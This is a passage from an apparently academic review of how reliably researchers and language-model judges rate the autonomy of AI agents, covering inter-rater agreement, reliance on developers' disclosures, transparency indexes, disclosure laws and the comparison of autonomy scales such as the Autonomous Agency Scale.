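|---|---|---|
| Disclosure channel | There is a licence and a way to report security problems | 1.00 |
| Clarification possible | The agent can ask about an unclear request | 0.99 |
| Tool inputs specified | Tool inputs have declared types or a formal structure | 0.95 |
| Emergency stop | A person can quickly halt the agent | 0.87 |
| Runs bounded | There is a limit on steps, time or spending | 0.84 |
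| Consequential actions controlled | Actions with real effects need approval or have other limits | 0.74 |
| Runs interruptible | A person can pause or stop a run from outside | 0.72 |
| Untrusted input separated | Outside content reaches the model as data, not instructions | 0.37 |
| Failures surfaced | The agent reports or handles errors | 0.22 |

Alpha was below 0.667 for 10 of the 40 capabilities. Some of these values are low because nearly every repository has the same rating. Alpha was 0.50 for whether someone else could run the agent from its instructions, but 74 of the 80 ratings were 2, and no judge gave a rating low enough to affect the stripes.

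The disagreement about failures was more serious. Naik and colleagues measured how far judges agreed that a safeguard fell short, using an index from 0 to 1. The index was 0.25 for reporting failures, 0.42 for separating untrusted input, and 0.82 for controlling consequential actions. The judges were therefore fairly consistent in identifying missing approval steps but much less so with hidden errors.

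Some of the high alpha values also need careful interpretation, because the formula leaves out abstentions. At least two judges gave a rating on "clarification possible" for only 17 of the 30 repositories. The alpha of 0.99 covers only those 17 and leaves out the 13 where most judges could not decide.

Abstentions also had a large effect on the final levels. Judges abstained when a key file was missing, and under the scoring rules an unrated safeguard could lower the published level. When a new panel of three judges read the same dossiers, it gave the same number of stripes to 27 of the 30 repositories, with a kappa of 0.79. In a separate comparison of 22 repositories, where the panel was different and most of the dossiers had changed, the number matched for only 11, with a kappa of 0.09. Alpha for the individual ratings was still 0.812 in that comparison, because it covered only the capabilities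 that both panels had rated.

The judges saw a median of 11 files per repository, while the median agent folder held about 134. In 22 cases, they left unrated a capability that could limit the final level. In every one of these cases, the material they asked for was in the repository but not in the dossier. Ding and colleagues also found 50% agreement when coders used different evidence. Two studies with different scales cannot establish a general rate of agreement, but both suggest that coders need to agree on what to read and how to rate it.

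### Tasks instead of products

Naik and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had human ratings in *The Delegation Divide*, but they rated tasks instead of products. They asked how far a current AI agent could take over each of 18,796 tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations. Their scale has four levels: no meaningful role, assistance to a person who does the task, partial delegation and full delegation.

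Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated the tasks one at a time. They disagreed on about a third of the tasks, and for those the lower level became the consensus. A group led by one of the paper's authors, with help from students, then rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers. Alpha between the human rating and the model consensus was 0.88.

This figure is high, but the human and model ratings matched exactly for only 71% of tasks. Ordinal alpha penalises near misses only lightly, and many of them were at the important boundary between partial and full delegation. Of the 50 tasks that the human rating put at full delegation, the models put 42 at partial delegation.

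The disagreement was mostly about whether a person still needs to check the finished work. Coders face a similar question when they decide whether an agent's user is an approver (L4) or only an observer (L5). The alpha of 0.88 would be of little help to a company that wanted to know which work needs human review.

The human rating is also not a fully independent standard. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño planned to have three people rate 1,500 tasks each, but changed the design because of time and cost. Nobody recorded who rated each task, so they can't calculate how much the raters agreed. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the models matched people as closely as people match each other.

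The ratings also depended on which model rated the tasks and how the researchers prompted it. By Sonnet's ratings, 35.3% of task time in world employment is at least partly delegable, compared with 51.4% by Haiku's. Both models' ratings were fairly stable when they rated the same tasks again, with kappas of 0.97 and 0.88, so random variation cannot explain the gap.

In the main study, a one-line prompt described each model as an expert rater of occupational tasks. For a sample of 1,500 tasks, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño replaced it with a coding tool's default prompt, which describes the model as an agent with tools. Sonnet's average rating rose from 1.04 to 1.53 on the scale from 0 to 3, and its kappa with the human rating fell from 0.85 to 0.61. Haiku's average barely changed. In an earlier trial, ratings also differed noticeably when the models rated 25 tasks in one request instead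 of separately. The kappa between the two methods was 0.60 for Sonnet and 0.56 for Haiku.

A team that used a model to rate AI products could meet the same problems, and repeating the same prompt would not reveal them.

### Shared errors

Models may agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly for 20% of products. If their errors are independent, they will be unanimous on about 52% of products, and only about 1.5% of those unanimous answers will be wrong. If they all make the same errors, they will be unanimous on every product, and 20% of those answers will be wrong.

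Models from one developer may have similar training, and the judges in *AgentStripes* also had the same prompt and dossiers. If a README file describes an approval step that the code never uses, all three might accept the description. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' "errors are correlated and agreement overstates independence". Their software confirmed that 99% of the judges' quotations were in the cited files, which helps guard against invented evidence. This does not show that the quotations support the ratings, and a planned check of this has not taken place.

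Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had Claude Opus 5.5 rate 1,500 tasks with access to web search, and its kappa with the consensus was 0.87. They treat this as a check of consistency, not validation, because the same company developed all three models.

Naik and colleagues cite research by Ahmed and colleagues on ten annotation tasks in software engineering, in which agreement among models predicted their agreement with people. Models agreed with people almost as closely as people agreed with each other on some of those tasks, but much less closely on others. A team would therefore need to test models on the field it wants them to code.

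For agency ratings, models are better suited to finding evidence and providing a second reading than to replacing human coders. They can search a long repository for an approval setting and quote the relevant line, which a person can check quickly. Neither study tested models on deciding whether such a setting makes a product L4 or L5. A fair test would have several people rate a sample of products independently, then compare the models with each person and the people with one another. Using models from different companies would make shared errors less likely, though inaccurate documentation could still cause the same error in all of them.

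### Which attributes coders agree on

The results do not divide very well into dimensions of agency that coders agree on and dimensions they disagree on. The table groups the closest measures by subject. The percentages are raw agreement and the other figures are kappa or alpha, so they are not directly comparable across columns.

| Subject | Cihon and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Naik and colleagues |
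|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Human-in-the-loop, 0.65 | Autonomy level, 50% | Consequential actions controlled, 0.74 |
| What the agent can do or affect | Actions, 0.30; environment, 0.60 | Not rated | Execution isolated, 0.75 |
| What others can inspect | Observability, 0.47 | Released materials, 90% | Runs traceable, 0.83 |
| Goal complexity | Not rated | Not rated separately | Not rated |

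Agreement varies considerably within each subject, and the wording of the question may explain much of the difference. Coders generally agreed more when they could look for something specific, such as a licence, a declared input type or a setting with three values, than when they had to judge whether information was meaningful to a user or whether a tool's actions counted as arbitrary. If wording does explain the difference, coders should agree more on a list of an agent's tools and permissions than on a single grade for its actions, but none of these studies compared the two.

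Some results don't fit this pattern. Whether an agent checks that its actions worked seems to require interpretation, yet the three Claude judges had an alpha of 0.87. They had an alpha of zero on whether an agent's instructions are clear and in one place, even though 75 of their 76 ratings were the same. The pattern is therefore only a reasonable hypothesis. The evidence from studies that don't rely on language models as judges is also limited, since there are two, each covering ten systems, and in one of them the coders read different material.

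There is least evidence of coder agreement for the ratings that companies and regulators are most likely to see. None of these studies had independent coders rate commercial products on the L1 to L5 scale from the same documents. None reports a separate agreement figure for goal complexity. Cihon and colleagues did not score the goals that an agent sets or pursues because these depend partly on the underlying model, and they doubted that reading code would be enough to rate them.

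## How much do the ratings depend on what developers disclose?

The company that sells an agent usually wrote most of the documents used to rate it. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues used official documentation, company blogs, help centres, security pages and developer conference videos. They also recorded some outside reports of security flaws.

Some fields record the developer's own claims by design. The product description is the developer's main marketing headline, and the benchmark field includes only results that the developer reported. Coders judge the autonomy level themselves, but most of the facts they use come from the developer.

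### What a coder can check alone

| Source | What it can show about autonomy | What a coder can check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing text | Which tasks the seller wants buyers to hand over | That the seller made the claim |
| Help pages | Settings, defaults and requests for approval | Whether the product matches, if the coder has an account |
| System cards | Results of the developer's own tests | Little, unless the developer releases the tests |
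| Demo videos | One run that the seller chose to show | What appears on screen, but not what an editor cut |
| Correspondence | Corrections and unpublished facts | Only what the coder can also find in public or in the product |
| Product interface | Takeover buttons, editable plans and approval prompts | Most visible controls, under the settings tried |

Help pages are often the most useful written sources because their claims are specific enough to test. If a help page says an agent asks before every purchase, a coder with an account can check by trying to buy something. Marketing text is usually too vague to test. For example, "handles your shopping" fits L3, L4 and L5 equally well.

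A system card, in which a developer describes its tests of a system and the risks it found, contains more detail but is harder to check. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four of the 30 products. Other security documents can be even less detailed. HubSpot reports that an outside firm simulated an attack on Breeze, its business agent, but it publishes neither the method nor the results, so a coder has only HubSpot's word that the test took place.

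Demo videos can mislead even when nothing in them is false. If the user in a video never touches the keyboard, the agent may be an L5 agent, the user may have switched on automatic approval beforehand, or an editor may have cut the approval screens to save time.

Correspondence is the hardest source for readers to assess. Staufer and colleagues promised to keep companies' emails confidential and incorporated the companies' comments into the final entries. The promise may have made companies more willing to reply, but it means readers cannot tell which entries changed at a company's request.

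### "None found" and "None"

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the Index's 1,350 entries (17%). Most of these gaps are about safety. The Index has eight safety entries for each product, 240 in total, and 135 of them (56%) have no information. If both counts define missing information the same way, only about 8% of the remaining entries are empty. Business platforms had no information for 66% of their safety entries, browser agents for 60% and chat products for 44%.

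Unchecked statements are therefore probably a bigger problem for the autonomy ratings than blank entries. Some of the gaps do concern agency, though. Sandboxing limits an agent's action scope by confining it to an isolated environment, but Staufer and colleagues found it documented for only nine products. For many business platforms, they could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

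In the Index, "None" means that the coders confirmed a feature's absence, and "None found" means that they found no public information about it. For example, a product marked "None found" for an emergency stop may have one that the company never described. Recording both answers as "no" would therefore treat missing information as evidence that the feature is absent. Even "None" can depend on disclosure, because without experiments, coders can usually confirm a feature's absence only if the interface makes it obvious or the developer admits it.

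An autonomy rating can come out too low or too high when a developer leaves out information. Suppose a company sells an agent that pays invoices. By default, the agent asks an employee to approve each payment, which fits L4. It also has an overnight mode that pays without asking and gives nobody a way to intervene, which fits L5. A coder who knows about both would write L4–L5, but will probably write only L4 if the help pages omit the overnight mode, or only L5 if they omit the approval step.

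Ratings tend to be higher when the developer doesn't mention a control, and lower when it doesn't mention a hands-off mode. If the help pages mention neither, coders have to guess from similar products, and two coders who make the same guess will agree perfectly whether or not it is right.

The companies could have filled such gaps, but few did. Staufer and colleagues sent out draft entries on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January, a period that included the Christmas and New Year holidays. Of those they contacted, 23% responded in some way, and they received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. They attribute the first edition's higher response rate to the academic groups whose systems it included.

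An entry may be wrong even if the company did not object to it. The company's staff may not have read the draft, or they may have left an error uncorrected because it flattered the company. The four products whose companies made substantive comments may now have better entries than the other 26, but readers cannot account for this because the Index does not identify those four.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

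A related project has measured how much developers' answers can change a score. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) rates companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models underlying many AI products. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the energy it used in training. The index scores disclosure, so a company that publishes its carbon emissions earns the point however large they are. A high score does not indicate how autonomous a company's products are.

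Researchers gathered evidence differently for each of the three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For the first, they searched for public information themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked developers to submit reports covering every indicator. They worried that searching for themselves would mean overlooking information scattered across the internet and having to judge whether vague passages met an indicator. They also wanted to reduce the work of searching and let developers publish new facts. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used both methods because only seven of the 13 companies they scored submitted reports.

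| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the evidence | Researchers | Developers | Developers for 7, researchers for 6 |
| Raw agreement between two coders | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Average final score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Score change linked to developers' input | 1.25 points, for the 8 that contested scores | 14.2 points, from newly disclosed information | 9.71 points, after companies saw draft scores |

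The three score changes measure different things. In 2023, companies could contest a draft score only by pointing to information that was already public. Eight of the ten companies contested scores, an average of 8.75 each, and gained an average of 1.25 points. The researchers had therefore made few mistakes that companies could prove from the public record. Many of the challenges came from misunderstandings about what an indicator meant.

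In 2024, companies could add information they had never published. They did so for an average of 16.6 indicators, which raised their scores by 14.2 points. In 2025, after seeing draft scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. Most of the score changes followed from the companies' responses, but a few came from the researchers applying their criteria more consistently.

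The clearest example is AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. Its score rose from 25 to 75 between the first two editions, although the researchers assessed the same model, Jurassic-2, using the same indicators and thresholds. Newly disclosed information accounted for roughly half of the company's points in 2024. OpenAI's score for GPT-4, also assessed in both editions, rose by one point. The researchers therefore could not have told from public documents whether a company with a low score in 2023 had much more to disclose.

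In the 2025 edition, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers prepared. Part of the reason is that companies can disclose facts that no outsider could find. But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues therefore compared the two groups on six indicators that only cover what a company has already made public, such as a change log. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller in relative terms than the gap in overall scores, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

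Researchers also miss public information. For the six companies without their own reports, Wan and colleagues ran an AI search agent alongside the human search. On average, the agent found more relevant information than the people did on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and the people found more on eight. The agent was best at finding facts scattered across many pages, though it also returned irrelevant material that an expert had to remove.

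That result is a reason for caution about "None found" entries in the AI Agent Index, because experienced researchers with a fixed list of questions still overlooked public facts. The Index's coders used an AI check of their own, which may have caught some omissions, but neither people nor AI can find what a company has not published.

### Close agreement about one source

Coders continued to agree on most items throughout these changes. In 2023 two researchers gave the same score on 85.2% of 1,000 items, with a kappa of 0.67. In 2024 they agreed on 85.3% of 1,400 items, and in 2025 on 89.4% of 1,300. Neither later edition reports kappa. If both coders in 2025 awarded about 31% of points, as in the draft scores, chance agreement would be about 57% and kappa about 0.75.

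The average score rose by 21 points between 2023 and 2024, while agreement rose by 0.1 percentage points. Agreement depended on how coders interpreted the evidence they had, so the 2023 rate could not be used to predict how much more companies would disclose the next year. A team that reported only that rate would have seemed equally reliable whether AI21 Labs had disclosed all the relevant information or a third of it.

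Relying on developers' disclosures is a limited problem for a transparency index, because a company earns the point for publishing its energy use even if the figure is wrong. An agency rating depends on what the system actually does. If two coders both accept a developer's statement that its agent asks before paying, their agreement is based on one piece of evidence, from a source with an interest in the rating.

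Better-written disclosures could make agreement between coders misleading. In 2025, the researchers gave companies example disclosures for each indicator for the first time. Wan and colleagues say the examples made companies' answers more standardised, and that almost every answer from IBM, the top scorer, follows the example's format. Agreement also reached its highest level that year, but many indicators had changed too, so the examples may not be the cause.

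Clear answers are useful in a transparency report, but developers who learned that the rubric's term for an L4 user is "approver" could start using that word in their help pages. Coders would then find L4 easy to assign, and their agreement would reflect the developers' familiarity with the rubric.

However, developers sometimes overlook evidence in their own favour. In the first edition, the researchers sometimes found documents that satisfied an indicator although the company did not think so. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that relying on companies' reports rules out such discoveries, because an indicator that a company leaves blank scores zero. A coder who asks the developer and also searches independently can find information that the company left out or did not recognise as relevant.

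### Reasons to overstate and understate autonomy

A company selling an agent to a business has a reason to exaggerate how much the agent does alone, since the buyer is paying to save labour. It may prefer to emphasise human control when it talks to a regulator, an insurer or a court. Under the liability scheme of Soder and colleagues, for example, moving an agent from level 3 to level 4 could shift some responsibility from its user to its developer.

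Companies similarly publish more about what their models can do than about their risks. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. They point out that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could invite lawsuits. In the AI Agent Index, nine products have published capability benchmarks and 25 have no published results from internal safety tests. These figures suggest that coders will find more evidence of what an agent can do than of where it fails and needs help, though they do not show that anyone misstated an autonomy level.

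US authorities have pursued at least two companies over exaggerated claims of automation. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that its voice system for taking drive-through orders eliminated the need for human order-takers. In fact, most orders required human intervention. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud for allegedly telling investors that AI completed purchases without human involvement. According to the indictment, contractors did the work and the rate of automation was effectively zero.

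Neither product is in the Index, and the Nate case as described here rests on an allegation, but both show a weakness in ratings based on documentation. A coder who read that an app completed purchases by itself could reasonably have assigned L4 or L5. Trying the app might not have helped, because a purchase made by a hidden worker can look the same to the customer as one made by software. To find out which it was, the coder would have needed the company's internal records or someone with access to its operations.

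Evidence of understatement is more indirect. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, has argued that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user. Staufer and colleagues report that the company uses this argument to justify ignoring websites' robots.txt files. Perplexity is presenting the agent as an extension of the user, yet the Index rates Comet L4 to L5.

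Both descriptions could be accurate, since a user can choose a task and then have no control over how the agent does it. Perplexity was also making a point about web access, not proposing an autonomy level. But a coder who read only that statement would get a different impression of Comet from one who read an advertisement for hands-free shopping. Recording each source's intended audience would help, because statements to customers and statements in a legal dispute are likely to stress different features.

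There is no known equivalent of the Presto case in which a company lowered an agent's stated autonomy level to escape a rule. Few rules yet depend on such a level, so companies have had little reason to try. That could change if regulators or large buyers adopt the ratings. Bommasani and colleagues warn that companies can game a transparency score. An autonomy level would be easy to game because a developer could add an approval prompt that users learn to click without reading. The product's rating would then drop from L5 to L4, though the product would work much as before.

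Companies also have ordinary reasons not to disclose information. Bommasani and colleagues heard that disclosure could create legal exposure, reveal trade secrets or require approval from lawyers, engineers and executives. Sometimes the developer did not have the information. The trade-secret argument is fairly strong for training methods but weak for approval settings, which every customer can see. Lack of information is a more convincing reason for business platforms, whose developers may not know what permissions each customer has given an agent.

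### What each remedy would let a coder verify

| Remedy | What it could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Code access | Default approvals, available tools and limits on a run | Settings on the company's servers and how the model behaves |
| Hands-on testing | Whether takeover, approval and stop controls work in the tasks tried | Rare behaviour and hidden human labour |
| Outside evaluators with internal access | How often people intervene, and whether internal records match public claims | Anything the evaluator may not see or publish |
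| Mandatory disclosure | The developer's answer to a fixed question | Whether the answer is true, unless someone checks it |

Seven of the 30 products in the Index have an open-source framework, including Browser Use, n8n and OpenAI's Codex, but the coders read only the documentation and introductory files. Checking the code of those seven would be an easy improvement, particularly for default settings and tools. Checking the other 23 would require the developers' cooperation. Coders can also disagree when they inspect code, as Cihon and colleagues found when their coders rated what agents could do.

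Hands-on testing would help most with closed-source commercial products. A coder could set up a test account, ask the agent to make a small purchase, try to take over halfway through and then press stop. The coder could then rely on what they observed instead of the developer's description, and a second coder could repeat the test using a log of the settings and prompts.

As with Comet, testing cannot prove that an agent never asks for approval, but it can put an upper limit on how often the agent is likely to ask. If an agent makes n purchases without asking, and each purchase has the same independent chance of triggering a request, the upper 95% limit on that chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 30 purchases the limit is about 9.5%, so the agent might still ask about once in every 11 purchases. The uncertainty would be greater if requests depend on the website or the price, because 30 similar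 purchases would not show how the agent behaves on other websites or at other prices.

Outside evaluators with access to usage records could measure how often customers approve, correct or stop an agent, and find out whether hidden workers complete some of its tasks. Coders can't settle either question by reading code or using a test account. Little of this evidence is public. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 products, and Wan and colleagues report that only five of 13 model developers named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risk.

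HubSpot's unpublished attack test shows that readers need more than the evaluator's name. They also need to know what the evaluator could see, who paid for the work and whether the company could remove findings. Without these details, a coder who relies on the evaluator instead of the developer is trusting a contract that only its parties have read.

Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they share much more with customers than with the public, and some took part in the project because customers had asked about transparency. So a large customer could also refuse to buy an agent unless the developer answers questions about approvals, permissions and stop controls. The answers would help the buyer, but they would help a public index only if the contract allowed publication.

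A simpler improvement would be to publish the corrections that companies request. The Foundation Model Transparency Index releases a report for each company, and in 2024 it marked newly disclosed information. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the project's web page, lists which reports the companies wrote and which the researchers prepared. An index of agents could likewise label the source of each autonomy rating, so readers could see whether it came from a help page, a coder's test or an email from the seller.

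### What disclosure laws require

Voluntary disclosure is unstable. The number of companies that submitted reports to the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025, although the researchers invited more companies. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but it did not do so in 2025 for the newer model that the researchers assessed. A legal duty to disclose could prevent such reversals, and a company that withheld the required information would be in breach of it.

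The main laws on foundation models make developers publish little that would help coders rate agency. Wan and colleagues describe the European Union's AI Act as requiring little public disclosure from model developers. The main thing developers must publish is a summary of their training data. Penalties for not complying began on 2 August 2026. The accompanying Code of Practice only encourages companies to consider publishing more. Bommasani and colleagues note that the Act also provides for disclosures to government and to businesses that build on a model, but coders outside those organisations would not normally see them.

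California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. None of these requirements obliges them to disclose a product's autonomy level, its approval settings or the tools it can use. A safety framework may cover the danger of a model acting without oversight but omit whether a particular product needs approval before spending money.

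One difficulty is that these rules apply mainly to models and their developers, while autonomy depends on the product. A company could meet its duties for a model and disclose nothing about an agent that another company built with it. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting may not be enough and that structured requirements may be needed. For agency ratings, the most useful requirement would be a short list of facts about each product: the default and most permissive approval settings, the tools that can change something outside the conversation, and the ways a user can take over or stop a run. A coder with an account could check many of these facts in an afternoon.

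## Do different scales agree about the same product?

Even with complete information about a product, a coder has to choose a scale, and the choice could change the result. Convergent validity is whether scales meant to measure the same thing give matching results. Few products have published agency ratings on more than one scale, so we have little evidence about whether those ratings match. The closest comparison comes from *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026), which rates six systems. Three of them (Claude Code, Manus and ChatGPT) are also in the AI Agent Index.

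### Scores in use and when idle

Presgraves's scale is meant to measure how far a system acts on its own initiative. It has seven dimensions with levels from 0 to 5. A system at level 0 does nothing without direct input, and one at level 1 only reacts to explicit triggers. At level 2 a system follows fixed rules or schedules, at level 3 it adapts to context, and at level 4 it starts actions from an internal state. At level 5 it sets and revises its own goals, but no system in the study reached that level.

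Each dimension gets two scores, one for tasks and conversations that a user has started and one for idle periods. An idle product that only holds a notification for the user to open is at level 1. Scheduled work, such as an overnight digest, is level 2, and a context-aware response to an outside event is level 3. Level 4 requires passing the Idle-Gap Test, in which the evaluator removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, then looks for activity that comes from the system's internal state. A system that shows no such activity can score no higher than 3 when idle, however independently it works during a task.

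The table gives each product's score while in use, followed by its score while idle. Manus and Hermes are general-purpose agents, and Airi is a companion program that has changing moods and starts conversations itself.

| Dimension | Claude Code | Manus | ChatGPT | Siri | Hermes | Airi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive autonomy | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 4 / 4 |
| Temporal persistence (memory and identity over time) | 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 4 |
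| Environmental agency | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 4 |
| Social agency | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 4 |
| Creative agency | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 4 |
| Self-awareness | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| Goal formation | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 4 |
| Average | 2.29 / 0.57 | 2.43 / 0.71 | 1.57 / 0.86 | 1.71 / 0.29 | 2.43 / 1.86 | 3.71 / 3.86 |

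Claude Code, Manus and Hermes work fairly independently during a task, but when idle they act only on schedules. Only Airi received any scores of 4 for idle activity.

One coder, Presgraves, made all these ratings and also developed Airi, the top-scoring system. Airi's scores draw on about eleven months of direct use, while the other five products' scores are provisional and rest mainly on documentation available in May 2026. Presgraves discloses the conflict of interest, states that inter-rater reliability is unknown, and acknowledges that the scale developed alongside the systems it was first designed to score. The scores give some reason for concern about this last point. The other five products all score 1 for social agency and 2 for self-awareness, so in these ratings those two dimensions only separate Airi from the rest.

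Airi's idle scores also depend on a disputed distinction. Airi runs on a timer, which would normally mean level 2, but Presgraves argues that the timer only allocates computing time, while the content comes from Airi's internal state. This distinction is hard to apply to language models. If an hourly job has a model reread its own notes and write something, nobody could predict the text from the schedule, but the job still runs on a schedule. Presgraves accepts that a coder who rejects the distinction would cap the affected scores at 2. If all six of Airi's idle 4s fell to 2, its idle average would be 2.14, not far above Hermes at 1.86.

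On 16 July 2026, nine days after rescoring all six systems, Presgraves raised Airi's idle score for goal formation from 3 to 4, citing features released in June. Without that change, Airi's idle and in-use averages would both be 3.71, and no system would score higher when idle than in use.

### The same products in the AI Agent Index

| Product | Average in use | Idle average | AI Agent Index |
|---|---|---|---|
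| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 | L1–L4 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 | L1–L2 |

The Index also lists Manus among the chat products. The range of L1 to L3 that Staufer and colleagues give for chat assistants cannot be used as Manus's rating, because Claude Code is in the same group and reaches L4. Levels can therefore be compared for only two products.

Claude Code is more autonomous than ChatGPT by the upper ends of their ranges, and it also scores higher in use. ChatGPT scores higher when idle. Presgraves credits ChatGPT with overnight research and scheduled tasks, and gives it one point each for temporal persistence and social agency, where Claude Code gets none. The AI Agent Index entry describes ChatGPT as always returning to the user for instructions, which is reasonable for a conversation but leaves out scheduled work.

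No formula could convert one set of ratings into the other, because *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades the role left to the user, while the idle scores measure activity that the system starts itself. The difference is clearest for business workflows. HubSpot's Breeze agents are L5 in the Index when a database change triggers them and nobody is involved. Under Presgraves's rules, a response to such an event could earn at most level 3, and a nightly run only level 2. Conversely, a companion that starts conversations from its own internal state, but otherwise acts only when the user directs it, could reach level 4 for social agency when idle and still be L1.

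The Index also describes earlier versions of the products. It covers the end of 2025, and its ChatGPT entry lists models up to GPT-5.1, whereas Presgraves used evidence from May 2026 and rated ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Pro. Which Index entry to compare is also unclear, because Presgraves has a single rating for ChatGPT, while the Index rates ChatGPT Agent separately at L2 to L4. The plain ChatGPT entry is probably the closer match, since Presgraves gives ChatGPT no score above 2 in use, which would be surprising for an agent that chooses its own actions in a browser.

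The scales can be compared more directly on memory. Presgraves gives Claude Code level 1 for temporal persistence in use, the level for systems that keep context only within one session. Claude Code's entry in the AI Agent Index, however, lists a hierarchy of memory files. If Claude Code reads those files again in later sessions, level 2, which ChatGPT receives, seems a better fit. Changing this one score would raise Claude Code's average in use to 2.43, the same as Manus's, so the apparent difference between the two agents may come from how one coder interpreted one feature.

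### Averages and profiles

Claude Code's idle average is twice Siri's when all seven dimensions have equal weight, but other weights can reverse the order. Claude Code scores 2 for cognitive autonomy and 2 for creative agency, and Siri, Apple's voice assistant, scores 2 for temporal persistence. Every other idle score for the two products is 0, so their averages are 4/7 (0.57) and 2/7 (0.29). If a buyer who cares most about memory gives temporal persistence three times the weight of any other dimension, Claude Code's average falls to 4/9 (0.44) and Siri's rises to 6/9 (0.67). The two products tie when temporal persistence has double weight, and Siri ranks higher at any larger weight.

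Siri's only idle points come from background indexing on the device, and Presgraves concedes that this activity may belong to the device rather than to Siri. The average doesn't show this uncertainty. It also gives every step between levels equal weight, so moving from 0 to 1 counts as much as passing the Idle-Gap Test. Presgraves writes that the averages carry less information than their precision implies, and recommends reading the separate scores instead.

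Profiles still allow some rankings. Manus scores at least as high as Claude Code on every dimension, both in use and when idle, so on these ratings no choice of positive weights could put Claude Code ahead. Claude Code and Siri each score higher than the other on some dimensions, so ranking them requires deciding which dimensions matter more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Porter and colleagues, also present profiles and leave that decision to the reader.

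A buyer still has to choose one product. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, propose a compromise. A platform must first pass a set of yes-or-no tests on matters such as authorisation and human approval. Evaluators then rank the platforms that pass, using weights suited to the work. Under this rule, "no capability score should compensate for a failed authorisation control", whereas in a plain average a high score could.

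### The halo effect

Profiles are useful only if coders judge the dimensions separately. In a halo effect, a good overall impression of a product raises its scores on every dimension. A global bank's innovation laboratory organised a comparison of ten platforms for building agents, and Ali and colleagues looked for a halo effect in the scores. A panel of technical and business staff watched live demonstrations and scored the platforms from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, including memory, planning, tool use and ease of use. These dimensions concern capability more than agency, but coders who rate agency could also have difficulty judging dimensions separately.

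Cronbach's alpha for the nine dimensions was 0.98. This coefficient measures how closely scores on different dimensions rise and fall together, unlike Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between coders. In the published scores, the variances of the nine dimensions add up to about 26, while the variance of the platforms' total scores was about 198. That total variance would have been about 26 if the dimensions were uncorrelated, and roughly 230, the maximum, if all nine moved together perfectly.

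Eight of the nine dimensions correlated with the total at 0.93 or higher, while ease of use correlated at 0.66. Ali and colleagues conclude that the panel measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine". They attribute this to the demonstrations, which the laboratory had helped the vendors prepare.

Another explanation is that strong companies build products that are better in most respects. The platforms fell into widely separated groups, with the top five scoring 61.7 to 69.2 out of 90 and the rest 43 or less. For the top five alone, the published scores give a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.68. Within that group, the panel gave Letta the highest score for memory but the lowest total, and Microsoft the highest score for protocol support but the lowest for ease of use. The panel evidently distinguished some dimensions. However, selecting platforms by their totals tends to lower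 alpha, and five platforms is a very small sample.

The coders' individual scores could have helped to decide between these explanations. If coders who gave a platform a higher memory score than their colleagues also tended to give it a higher score for protocol support, the likely cause would be a general impression of the platform. But nobody kept the individual scores. Ali and colleagues had only averages, which mix coders' impressions with real differences between platforms, so they could not calculate inter-rater reliability. They also could not report the panel sizes directly, but inferred from the decimals in the averages that each platform had between about three and ten coders.

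When Ali and colleagues gave more weight to ease of use and tool use and less to evaluation and explainability, UiPath moved from last to first in the middle group of three platforms, but no platform changed groups. The groups are therefore more reliable than the exact ranks, although a halo effect could also have helped create the groups.

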